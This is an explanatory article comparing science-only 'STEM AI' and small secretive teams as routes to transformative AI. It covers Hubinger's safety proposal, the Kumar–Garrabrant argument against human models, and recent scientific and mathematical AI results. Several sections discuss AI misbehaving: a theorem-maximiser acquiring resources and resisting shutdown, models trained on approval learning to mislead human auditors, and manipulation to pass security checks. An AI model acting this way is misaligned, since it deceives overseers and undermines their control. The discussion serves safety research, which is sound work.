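# STEM AI and Skunkworks-style development as paths to transformative AI

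## What do "STEM AI" and "Skunkworks" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. People usually expect it to come from a large company that trains a model on an enormous collection of human writing and keeps making that model more capable. STEM AI and skunkworks-style development are two alternatives. A STEM AI is a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics, with information about people deliberately left out. A skunkworks-style project is a small, autonomous and secretive team building advanced AI. "Skunkworks" is also the name of a 2021 thought experiment about automated engineering design, which has almost nothing to do with small teams or secrecy.

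### Some basic terms

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the standard definition of transformative AI in 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined it by its effects, whereas other terms for very advanced AI are defined by abilities. Artificial general intelligence can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. AI could be transformative without being either. Karnofsky's more detailed definition includes several ways to qualify. AI systems could, unaided, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives the transition. They could do the work that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half its wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost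 of human workers. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly. The scientific route is the important one for STEM AI. Karnofsky deliberately allowed a system to count as transformative if it sped up a few important areas of science, even if it stayed weak everywhere else.

The bar for transformative AI is very high. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, found that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which usually refers to a far smaller change. His *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or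 the two world wars. A string of excellent new drugs would not come close to a change of that size.

A general model is trained on broad data, mostly human text, and can be used for many kinds of task. A narrow system is trained for a single domain, such as protein structure or formal proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and gives ranking search results and playing chess as examples of narrow work. STEM AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. A system that could do organic chemistry, bridge design and number theory would be broad by any ordinary standard, but it would not cover people as a subject.

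Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

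Models spend most of that compute learning in one of two ways. In prediction, a model guesses a missing piece of existing data, and training adjusts the model when the guess is wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic test, such as a mathematical proof checker. The source of the score matters a lot for STEM AI, because ratings contain information about what people like, while a proof checker's scores contain very little.

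Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last, and guesses range from days to decades.

### Where the names come from

The name "STEM AI" comes from Evan Hubinger, who in 2020 was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares ways to build powerful AI that would not turn against its makers. STEM AI is among the simplest. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a trained model, to make sure its computation dealt only with those problems.

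The proposal is to restrict a model's training data and also to inspect the model's internals. A laboratory that trained its model only on physics and never inspected it would have carried out only the first part.

STEM AI is meant to work without a human model, which is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people think, approve of or do. Hubinger expects a system without one to be much worse at deceiving people, and cites Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models* for a fuller version of the argument. He also cautions that the eleven schemes are his own versions and that other proponents might describe them differently.

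"Skunkworks" entered the discussion the following year. On 1 March 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo posted a thought experiment about AI timelines (when transformative AI might arrive) on the forum LessWrong. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where "OOM" means order of magnitude, he asked what AI developers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a trillion times more is 10^35. Training runs have grown since then, but a run of 10^26 FLOP is still only a billionth of that.

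Kokotajlo offered five answers, each a different research programme. The one headed "Skunkworks" opens with "What about STEM AI?" and describes how engineers might use the extra compute for very detailed simulation and automated search through possible designs. In the acknowledgements, Kokotajlo credits the idea to "Connor", evidently the AI researcher Connor Leahy, whom he also thanks by full name for comments on drafts.

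Kokotajlo uses "STEM AI" more loosely than Hubinger, whose term describes what a system learns and refers to one ignorant of human beings. In Kokotajlo's Skunkworks scenario, a copy of OmegaStar might run the design search. OmegaStar, another of the five answers, is a giant system that has trained on thousands of video games, read the entire internet and chatted with billions of people. It can fit the scenario because Kokotajlo describes the work the system does, which a general model could also do.

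### Lockheed's Skunk Works

The original Skunk Works built aeroplanes. In June 1943 the US Army badly wanted a jet fighter to answer the ones Germany was developing. On 8 June Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, took drawings to Wright Field in Ohio and promised a prototype within 180 days, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Shooting Star*. Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California, had no floor space to spare, so Johnson's people put up walls of old packing crates and roofed them with a rented circus tent. The team consisted of 23 engineers and 105 production workers, by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *TOP SECRET* (1993). They had the aircraft, the XP-80, ready on day 143, and it first flew on 8 January 1944. (The company's own history implies a deadline of 150 days, which makes the margin a good deal less dramatic.)

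In ordinary English, a skunkworks is any small group that a larger organisation shields from its own procedures. The term comes from Lockheed's "Skunk Works", now a trademark, where Kelly Johnson's engineers had been working for four months when the formal contract arrived on 16 October 1943. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* presents this as typical: a customer came with a request, and work began on a handshake. The name came from the group's secrecy and the smell of the factory next door. The engineers had orders to be careful how they answered the telephone, and one of them, Irv Culver, once answered with "Skonk Works", the place in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* where characters brewed a drink from skunks and old shoes.

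The Good Science Project quotes Johnson as writing, "What the Skunk Works does is secret. How it does it is not." Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* gives the method in his words. The manager has practically complete control and answers to a division president or someone higher. Rule three restricts the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10% and 25% of what a normal programme would use. The team writes few reports but must record important work thoroughly. Rule thirteen strictly controls outsiders' access to the project and its staff.

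In *Skunk Works Lessons Learned*, Skunk Works engineer Leland Nicolai (1997) later explained the reasoning behind each rule. He treats the ban on outsiders as a way to avoid costs and makes it the manager's job even on projects with no security requirement. He also shows that "small" is relative. The F-117 stealth fighter's management team numbered 20 to 30 people, but the Skunk Works directly employed 340 people on the demonstrator that preceded it, 2,500 in full-scale development and 4,000 in production. Even at that size, the program stayed secret. The F-117 first flew in June 1981 and, as the Los Angeles Times reported, was operational for several years before the government acknowledged its existence.

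Skunk Works kept its projects secret from the public, but the customer knew a great deal about them. Johnson's rules require a small project office on the customer's side and close daily contact with it, and Nicolai describes the Air Force and Lockheed discussing the F-117's problems every day. A private AI laboratory funded by investors may have no outsider who knows its work as well as the Air Force knew Lockheed's.

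Kokotajlo's scenario includes none of this. He doesn't mention team size or secrecy, and he asks readers to picture Skunkworks as "widely available", which is closer to the opposite of secret. He doesn't explain the name either, but presumably he, or Leahy, was thinking of Lockheed's reputation for fast engineering. Because the two ideas differ, "the Skunkworks scenario" here means the thought experiment about automated design, and "a skunkworks-style project" means one run by a small, closed team.

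### Two separate choices

Anyone who wants to build advanced AI has to make two decisions: what the system will learn from, and who will build it and how publicly. The decisions are independent, so all four combinations are possible.

| | Large company | Small, closed group |
|---|---|---|
| **General model** | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic); GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Safe Superintelligence |
| **Science only** | AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind) | Hypothetical: a small state or non-state group using automated design to build weapons |

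The top left is the familiar case. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to general models, and in November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that their newest models were tied on one composite index of capability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on biological data by one of the largest AI companies in the world. It is much narrower than the broad scientific system Hubinger had in mind, but it shows that training on science alone doesn't require secrecy or a small team.

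Safe Superintelligence is the clearest current example of a small team with very large aims. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (company website, quoted in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that the company had just over 50 employees in the summer of 2026 and that its work remained a mystery. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) noted that two years of work had produced no public demonstration. The same article reported a deal with the chip maker Nvidia that should multiply the company's training capacity by ten, so a company with few staff may still have a lot of compute.

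The bottom-right box is the hardest to fill, and its example fits only loosely. Kokotajlo worried that a widely available Skunkworks would make it much easier for minor nations and non-state groups to build weapons of mass destruction. But those groups would be using someone else's design tool, which might well contain a general model. A true example would be a closed team training its own science-only system, but if the team kept its secret well, outsiders wouldn't know the system existed.

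The two choices should be kept separate because arguments about one do not carry over to the other. Hubinger's hope for safety depends on what the system has never learned, regardless of how many people train it. Johnson's rules cover staff, paperwork and visitors, and a team could follow them to build a chatbot as easily as a jet. A secret STEM AI project would combine the two choices, and builders whom nobody oversees would control a system that perhaps cannot manipulate people.

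It is unclear whether a system trained on no ordinary human writing can keep up with general models trained on nearly all of it, or whether a team of a few dozen can get the compute and ideas that the largest companies spend billions on. If either route works, it is also unclear how much outsiders could oversee. Restricting a system's training data might make it easier to trust, while secrecy takes away most of what a regulator could examine. The pace of change could differ too. A science-only system might transform industry without doing much to improve AI itself, and a hidden project might be well into takeoff before anyone outside noticed.

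## How would a STEM AI be built, and why leave people out of it?

Hubinger uses a single sentence to describe how to build a STEM AI. He calls the permitted technical subjects the model's "sandbox", but doesn't name a dataset or training method, or explain how an inspector would know that the model had stayed inside it.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketched the training in slightly more detail in a February 2021 debate with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He used the board game Go as an example. A program can learn Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, because the rules are exact and the winner is obvious. Garrabrant thought a STEM AI might learn mathematics or simulated physics in a similar way, by practising on problems that unlimited computing power could solve by brute force. He admitted that he didn't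 know how to get from there to a useful technology such as a reliable brain scanner.

Developers would still need to inspect the trained model, even if its data left people out. A very capable model could work out things that nobody taught it, including something about the people who set its problems.

### Hubinger's four tests

Hubinger puts each of his eleven schemes through the same four tests. Outer alignment is whether developers would like a model that really pursued the objective they train for. Inner alignment is whether training will produce such a model, since a model can score well in training while following some other goal. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the scheme without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger includes the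 two competitiveness tests because doing nothing is perfectly safe in itself but leaves the danger from everyone else's AI unchanged.

STEM AI probably isn't outer aligned. Suppose developers reward a model for every theorem it proves. The model could prove more theorems if it had more computers and if nobody could switch it off. A perfect maximiser would therefore have reasons to take resources and resist its owners, even if it had no interest in people as such. Hubinger expects the best possible STEM AIs to be dangerous in this way. He doesn't think this rules out the approach, because a real model need not be a perfect maximiser, and developers might prevent this kind of optimisation from arising inside it.

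That hope depends on inner alignment, and a model that considers only technical problems could still create another model that considers other things. Designing a better learning algorithm is a technical problem, for instance, and the resulting algorithm might learn about anything it encountered, including people. The second model might also arise within the first one's own computation. Either way, it could undermine the STEM AI's safety, which depends on the AI not considering people. Hubinger notes that every alignment scheme has trouble extending its guarantees to models that a model creates, but he thinks the problem is especially bad for STEM AI.

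Hubinger suggests two remedies. One is to allow no internal optimisation, so no part of the model may search through possible outputs for the one that best serves some goal. He takes this from microscope AI, another of the eleven schemes, in which developers train a model purely to predict data and then study its internals to see what it has learned. But he doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between predicting and optimising. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to run some kind of search. The line is even harder to draw in engineering, because finding the lightest bridge that will carry a given load is itself a search.

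The other remedy is to allow optimisation only if it is short-sighted, or "myopic". A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as whether each step of a proof is valid, and ignores what the output will cause later. It would therefore have no reason to acquire computers to help it prove later theorems. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the model was myopic. Hubinger hopes this would be easier than detecting deception directly. He also expects both remedies to work better without a human model, because a system that models agents such as people is more likely to become an agent itself. He finds it "somewhat unclear" which approach is right.

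Hubinger left open whether STEM AI would be training competitive. That depends on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, and in 2020 he could cite promising work on theorem proving and protein folding but no clear trend. His most serious doubts were about performance competitiveness, and they came from leaving people out.

### Why a human model might be dangerous

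The fullest case for leaving people out is Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They start by distinguishing what people want on reflection from what they approve of with limited time and information. A human model usually captures approval, because that is what developers can collect data on. A system that aims at approval may drift from what people want.

In their main example, developers have built a very capable AI and want it to design a mass transit system for a new city. They aren't certain that it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, and then on data from some much stranger made-up cities. Each time it produces a sensible-looking design, with arguments and measurements to support it. The developers must then decide whether to give it data from the real city.

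Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether a good-looking design can be trusted depends heavily on whether the system that produced it has a model of humans. If the system knows only about transport, a transport design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what people find convincing, it could produce a bad design that persuades them. Such designs may be easier to produce than good ones, and the developers have only their own judgement to tell them apart. Kumar and Garrabrant call this problem a loss of "independent audits". They compare it to an exam, where a high score is weaker evidence that a student knows the subject if the student has studied only past papers.

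A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and an audit passes 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90 good designs and 90 bad ones pass, so a design that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Now suppose the system has learned to make its designs look good to the auditors, and 60% of the bad ones pass. Then 90 good designs and 540 bad ones pass, and that chance falls to about 14%.

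In general, if *g* is the share of designs that are good, *t* is the chance that a good design looks good and *f* is the chance that a bad one does, then

chance that a good-looking design is good = *gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

The ratio of *t* to *f* determines how much a pass should change anyone's mind. In the example, it falls from 9 to 1.5, which makes the audit nearly useless.

The example slightly understates the case for human models, because it keeps the share of good designs at 10% in both cases. A system that understands passengers may well design better transport for them. If 40% of its designs were good, 360 good ones and 360 bad ones would pass the audit, so a passing design would again have a 50% chance of being good. With these invented numbers, a human model would have to quadruple the share of good designs to make up for the weaker audit.

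Leaving people out wouldn't make the audit fully independent. Developers who find a flawed design will probably reject it and debug the system that produced it. Over many rounds, they would favour systems whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than it would be with a model of people, because it acts only when developers revise the system, while a system that models people can aim for approval every time it looks for an answer.

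### Do models learn to fool their auditors?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect that the invented numbers illustrate in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people are likely to approve. They used automatic stand-ins for human approval during training, then asked people to check the results. The checkers had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

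After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The models hardly got better at the tasks, but they invented more convincing evidence for their answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the checkers' simple tests. If the programming figures replace the invented values of *f*, and everything else stays the same, the chance that a passing answer is good falls from about 25% to 17%. This drop is much smaller than the one from 50% to 14% with the invented values, partly because people already accepted so many wrong programs before training.

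The experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories in the reading task so short that in roughly 87% of cases the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the right answer. The automatic judge saw none of the story. A model trained under these conditions can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the sign of cheating disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests on human checkers. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the original study greatly exaggerated the effect.

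Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were actually correct. Those models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, even though they had read plenty of human writing. Some of the benefit that Kumar and Garrabrant hope for may therefore come from scoring answers objectively, which developers could do without keeping a model ignorant of people.

Auditors can accept wrong answers even when the subject is technical. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared three general models' answers to problems about digital logic circuits. On seven questions, no model matched the official solution, but 68% of the students' judgements accepted a wrong answer as correct. The students seem to have relied on how plausible the explanations sounded. All three models had learned from human text, so the result can't show whether a STEM AI's mistakes would have been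 easier to spot.

### Bugs, manipulation and minds

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. Even with a perfect theory of safe AI, developers might implement it wrongly, and the damage would depend on what the system knew. If a mistake made a system pursue some goal without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer an abstract goal, like solving puzzles, because a mistake in a goal about human preferences could be much worse. For example, a wrong plus or minus sign would make the system pursue the opposite of what people want.

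OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2. A bug reversed the reward, so training favoured whatever human raters scored lowest. OpenAI had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A similar bug in a system that wrote proofs would presumably have produced bad proofs.

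Hubinger singles out the danger of manipulation. To hide its actions or talk its way past a security check, a system would need to predict what people would notice and how they would react, and a good human model would let it do so. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an AI design with an accurate human model is only a small change away from one that manipulates people, so a modest error could turn the first into the second.

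The last danger they connect with bugs is that an outsider could make an AI give in by threatening its owners' values, if the AI accurately represents those values and cares about them. Shah found this unconvincing because such threats work only on an AI that cares about what its owners care about, and he would much rather have that AI than one that doesn't.

Two further worries depend on how closely a system's predictions resemble real people. The first is what Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of beings that exist inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed prediction of a suffering person might itself involve suffering. The second is that a system may have to do some planning to predict someone who makes plans, and part of the system could end up with goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant consider the added risk from these unexpected agents small.

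### What they concede, and what Shah replied

*Thoughts on Human Models* also lists four difficulties with its own proposal. One is that it isn't obvious how anyone would use a system without a human model to make the future go well. A machine that proves theorems or builds things atom by atom gives its owners power, but nothing in it directs that power towards good ends.

A STEM AI may also learn to model people without anyone intending it. The task of designing a transit system contains information about people because the system is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. Only experiments with filtered training data can show how much of this a model picks up.

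The third difficulty is specification, or stating exactly what a system should do. People leave out things they care about when they write down a goal, and a system that understands people can fill the gaps. If the system had no model of humans, people would have to turn every useful task into a complete technical problem themselves. Finally, human thinking may be a good guide to solving hard problems, in which case a system that couldn't learn from it would perform worse.

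By 2021 Garrabrant had come to think that the essay left out the best reason for avoiding human models, which is that inspectors could more easily check whether a system complied. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. So he would ban all thinking about people, even when harmless, provided that the system could still be powerful enough to be useful.

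Shah agreed that the line would be easier to draw, but thought the ban's drawbacks were too great. People can give an AI feedback on its results, such as whether a simulated bridge stood up, and on the reasoning behind them. Nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of people, so a system that learns from feedback on its reasoning will also learn about the people who give it. Avoiding human models therefore rules out this kind of oversight, which Shah thinks could make AI much safer. He guessed that feedback on reasoning would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a figure he admitted making up. In sales or marketing it would add perhaps 1%, because the work already involves so much information about people.

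His objection applies more to feedback than to inspection. Developers who look inside a STEM AI, find a problem and discard the model have taught it nothing about themselves, but they begin to do so if they adjust the model in response to what they saw. Discarding version after version also brings back the slower pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described, which favours systems that happen to pass inspection.

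Garrabrant conceded that a STEM AI would carry its own danger. Without human reasoning to copy, developers might have to find good reasoning through an enormous search, much like evolution, and the result could be very hard to understand. He thought this risk was too different from manipulation to compare directly, and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah thought a rival plan was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. In that plan, an AI learns from people how to break problems into parts, and people oversee its work.

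They also discussed how smart a STEM AI could safely be. Shah was fairly comfortable with one somewhat smarter than people, because it wouldn't know enough about people to turn on its owners successfully. He was more worried about a vastly smarter one than about a system trained with human oversight. If the STEM AI needed more resources to achieve its goals, it would have a reason to study the outside world, and it might learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant didn't want anyone to rely on STEM AI forever either. He saw it as a way to get through a dangerous period.

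Shah did support part of the programme. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whatever the training method. He thought that what a system learns about people depends mostly on the job it does, and less on whether people take part in its training.

### It can't help to align the next AI

Hubinger thinks a STEM AI would perform very well for some purposes. Problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology don't involve modeling humans, and solving them might be worth more than anything else advanced AI could do.

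Many people want the first advanced AI to help make the second one safe, and Hubinger thinks STEM AI would do badly at this. Aligning an AI means getting it to do what people want, but a STEM AI's safety comes from not considering people at all, so alignment research lies outside its sandbox. Hubinger says every other scheme on his list could contribute to that research. A STEM AI might instead produce technology that makes the next AI much easier to build but no easier to control. He compares this outcome to Bostrom's "vulnerable world", in which technology has made catastrophe easy to cause and society has no adequate way to prevent it.

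He may be slightly too strict, since some alignment research is close to pure mathematics. A STEM AI could perhaps prove theorems about how learning algorithms behave. But much of the relevant mathematics is about agents and their goals, and Shah thought general reasoning about agents should probably stay outside the sandbox too. During the 2021 debate, a listener pointed out that a system might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human, as long as it knew they were some kind of agent. A cautious developer might therefore have to leave out decision theory and game theory, even though they are ordinary parts of mathematics and useful for thinking about alignment.

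Another problem is that one company's STEM AI would not by itself stop a rival from building a dangerous general model a year later. Hubinger suggests that the new technology might give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to prevail over everyone else, and that they could then invest heavily in aligning more useful systems. Shah said he would bet against this because he thought even superb technology would be hard to turn into that much influence unless its owner was already a major power.

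Hubinger partly answers the alignment objection by suggesting that the STEM AI be aimed at technologies that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation. This means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. The STEM AI would contribute the scanner and the computers, and emulated people would do the alignment research. Donald Hobson, who took part in the discussion after the 2021 debate, imagined copies of safety researchers working for a hundred virtual years while five minutes passed outside.

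Hubinger is doubtful, and considers it "quite unclear" whether a STEM AI could do this or whether it would help. Emulation would also bring back a problem that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid, because an emulated researcher might be conscious and her employers could mistreat her. And a system would have to learn about brains to design a brain scanner, so its developers would have to decide how much neuroscience to allow into the sandbox.

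## Do systems trained only on science keep pace with general models?

Systems trained only on science have fallen behind in mathematics, where general models appear to have done most of the work behind the famous results of 2026. In weather forecasting and other work with physical data, the leading systems still include models trained without any text. Hubinger asked in 2020 whether a team could train a STEM AI without losing its lead over rivals. The answer now depends on the science and on how strictly one defines "only science", because even a specialised mathematical system may rely on a general model for part of its work.

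### Proteins, storms and fluids

AlphaFold 2 has some of the narrowest training of any well-known scientific AI. Google DeepMind trained it on protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades and on large databases of protein sequences. Given a new protein, it gathers similar sequences from other organisms and looks for positions that tend to change together. Two such positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a mutation at one often has to compensate for a mutation at the other. AlphaFold 2 uses clues like these to predict where the atoms go. It transformed the field, and two DeepMind researchers won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024, as Observer noted.

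Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, learns from a wider range of data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe training it on about 20 terabytes of global weather records and a 10-megabyte table of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model takes two successive states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then feeds each prediction back in as input until the forecast reaches 15 days. Small random changes to the network at each step make each run different, so forecasters get a range of possible storms.

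For storms in 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones' five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based global system and 335 km for GenCast, an earlier AI weather model. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialised regional simulation, even though its weather data are too coarse to show a storm's strongest winds. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls how it does this an open research question. Part of the explanation is that the model learns about weather and storms together. The weather archive is about two million times larger than the storm table, and what the model learns from one improves its predictions of the other. So a model can transfer knowledge from one kind of data to another without any text.

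Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor, wants to cover much more of physics with a single model. She co-founded Accelerated Understanding, a start-up whose models simulate physical processes, according to Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026). Her approach uses neural operators, a type of network she helped invent. An ordinary network might learn to predict the temperature at 100 fixed points on a metal plate. A neural operator learns how the whole temperature pattern changes over time, as Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems* explains, so it can also predict temperatures between those points. One common version breaks the pattern into waves of different lengths, adjusts each wave by a learned amount, and adds them up again.

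The main attraction of systems trained only on science is their speed. Caltech reports that a neural operator can simulate the plasma in a fusion reactor a million times faster than standard methods, to predict when the plasma will suddenly lose its heat. At that speed, engineers can test designs that nobody would have bothered with before.

Accelerated Understanding hopes to do for the physical world what GPT did for language, with one model for fluids, semiconductors and energy. Data are a serious obstacle, according to Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, a summary of a podcast with the founders. People had already written the text on the internet, but someone has to measure or simulate every turbulent flow. Walrus and AION-1, two research models with a similar aim, learn from many experiments or areas of research at once, in the hope that physical principles from one problem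 will help with another, according to Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words*. AION-1 learns from astronomical surveys.

Of these systems, the broad physics models come closest to Hubinger's sandbox because they cover more than one problem and their data contain almost nothing about people. But predicting how a physical system will behave is only part of science. Hubinger's STEM AI would also have to invent and prove things, and the best example of that is a system that works on mathematics.

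### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Garrabrant used Go to illustrate how a STEM AI might learn, and AlphaProof is almost a direct test of his idea. It adapts the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain how they replaced the game board with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

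A proof in Lean is built from "tactics", small commands that change what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's network takes the remaining goal, generates several possible tactics and estimates how much work is left. A search program tries these tactics, focusing mostly on the promising ones, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it uses, so training favors short proofs. When a goal splits into several parts, only the longest part counts towards the score. Suppose one split leaves parts that need three and eight more steps, and another leaves parts that need five and six. Both take eleven steps in total, but the first loses eight points and the second loses six. The scoring therefore rewards splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty, which is often a sensible approach.

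Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words or symbols) of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It then began to learn by trial and error, which required far more problems than anyone had written in Lean, so the team used a version of Gemini, Google's general model, to translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. A bad translation did little harm because it still gave AlphaProof a precise statement to prove or disprove.

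In 2024 the team tested AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

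AlphaProof had help with the three problems it solved, though. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For those that required an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property", Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, then spent two to three days on each proof, training itself on easier or slightly altered versions of the problem. The result depended on a general model and several human experts as well as a specialised prover, so science-only training doesn't deserve all the credit.

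AlphaProof solved more problems when given far more computing power. On a collection of past olympiad problems, it solved 33.2% with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips per problem and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem, 360,000 times as much. Even then, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

### The mathematics results of 2026

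In their paper, Hubert and colleagues could still describe the olympiad as out of reach for ordinary language models, but general models have since gone far beyond it. By July 2026, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which introduces a set of unsolved problems for tracking AI's mathematical ability.

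The clearest evidence about which kind of model produced a result comes from the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you place *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1 + δ, for some fixed δ above zero. A mathematician soon showed that δ could be 0.014. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose. Nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or built a special search program around it.

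An internal version of Astra later solved ten more open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost customers roughly $2,000.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased model, found the proof around 88 hours after the effort began. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it.

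OpenAI's unreleased model was most likely a general model, used with a proof checker at the end and staff who moved agents to the most promising problem and passed ideas between groups. OpenAI didn't explicitly call it general, but it compared the model with GPT-6 Astra and reported unprecedented results on its benchmarks, "including mathematics", which would be an odd phrase for a model trained only to do mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes an advanced model that the public can't use.

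The same model probably also produced the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released in October. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI tried it on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took three hours' worth of computing on average. The papers settled or made progress on 90 of the 500 problems in one ranking of the most important in mathematics.

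The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved on 20 November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's general model. Over about six weeks, Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue and Claude developed the arguments. By the end, he admitted that Claude had left him far behind, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Several independent programs have checked it, but no one yet understands all of it.

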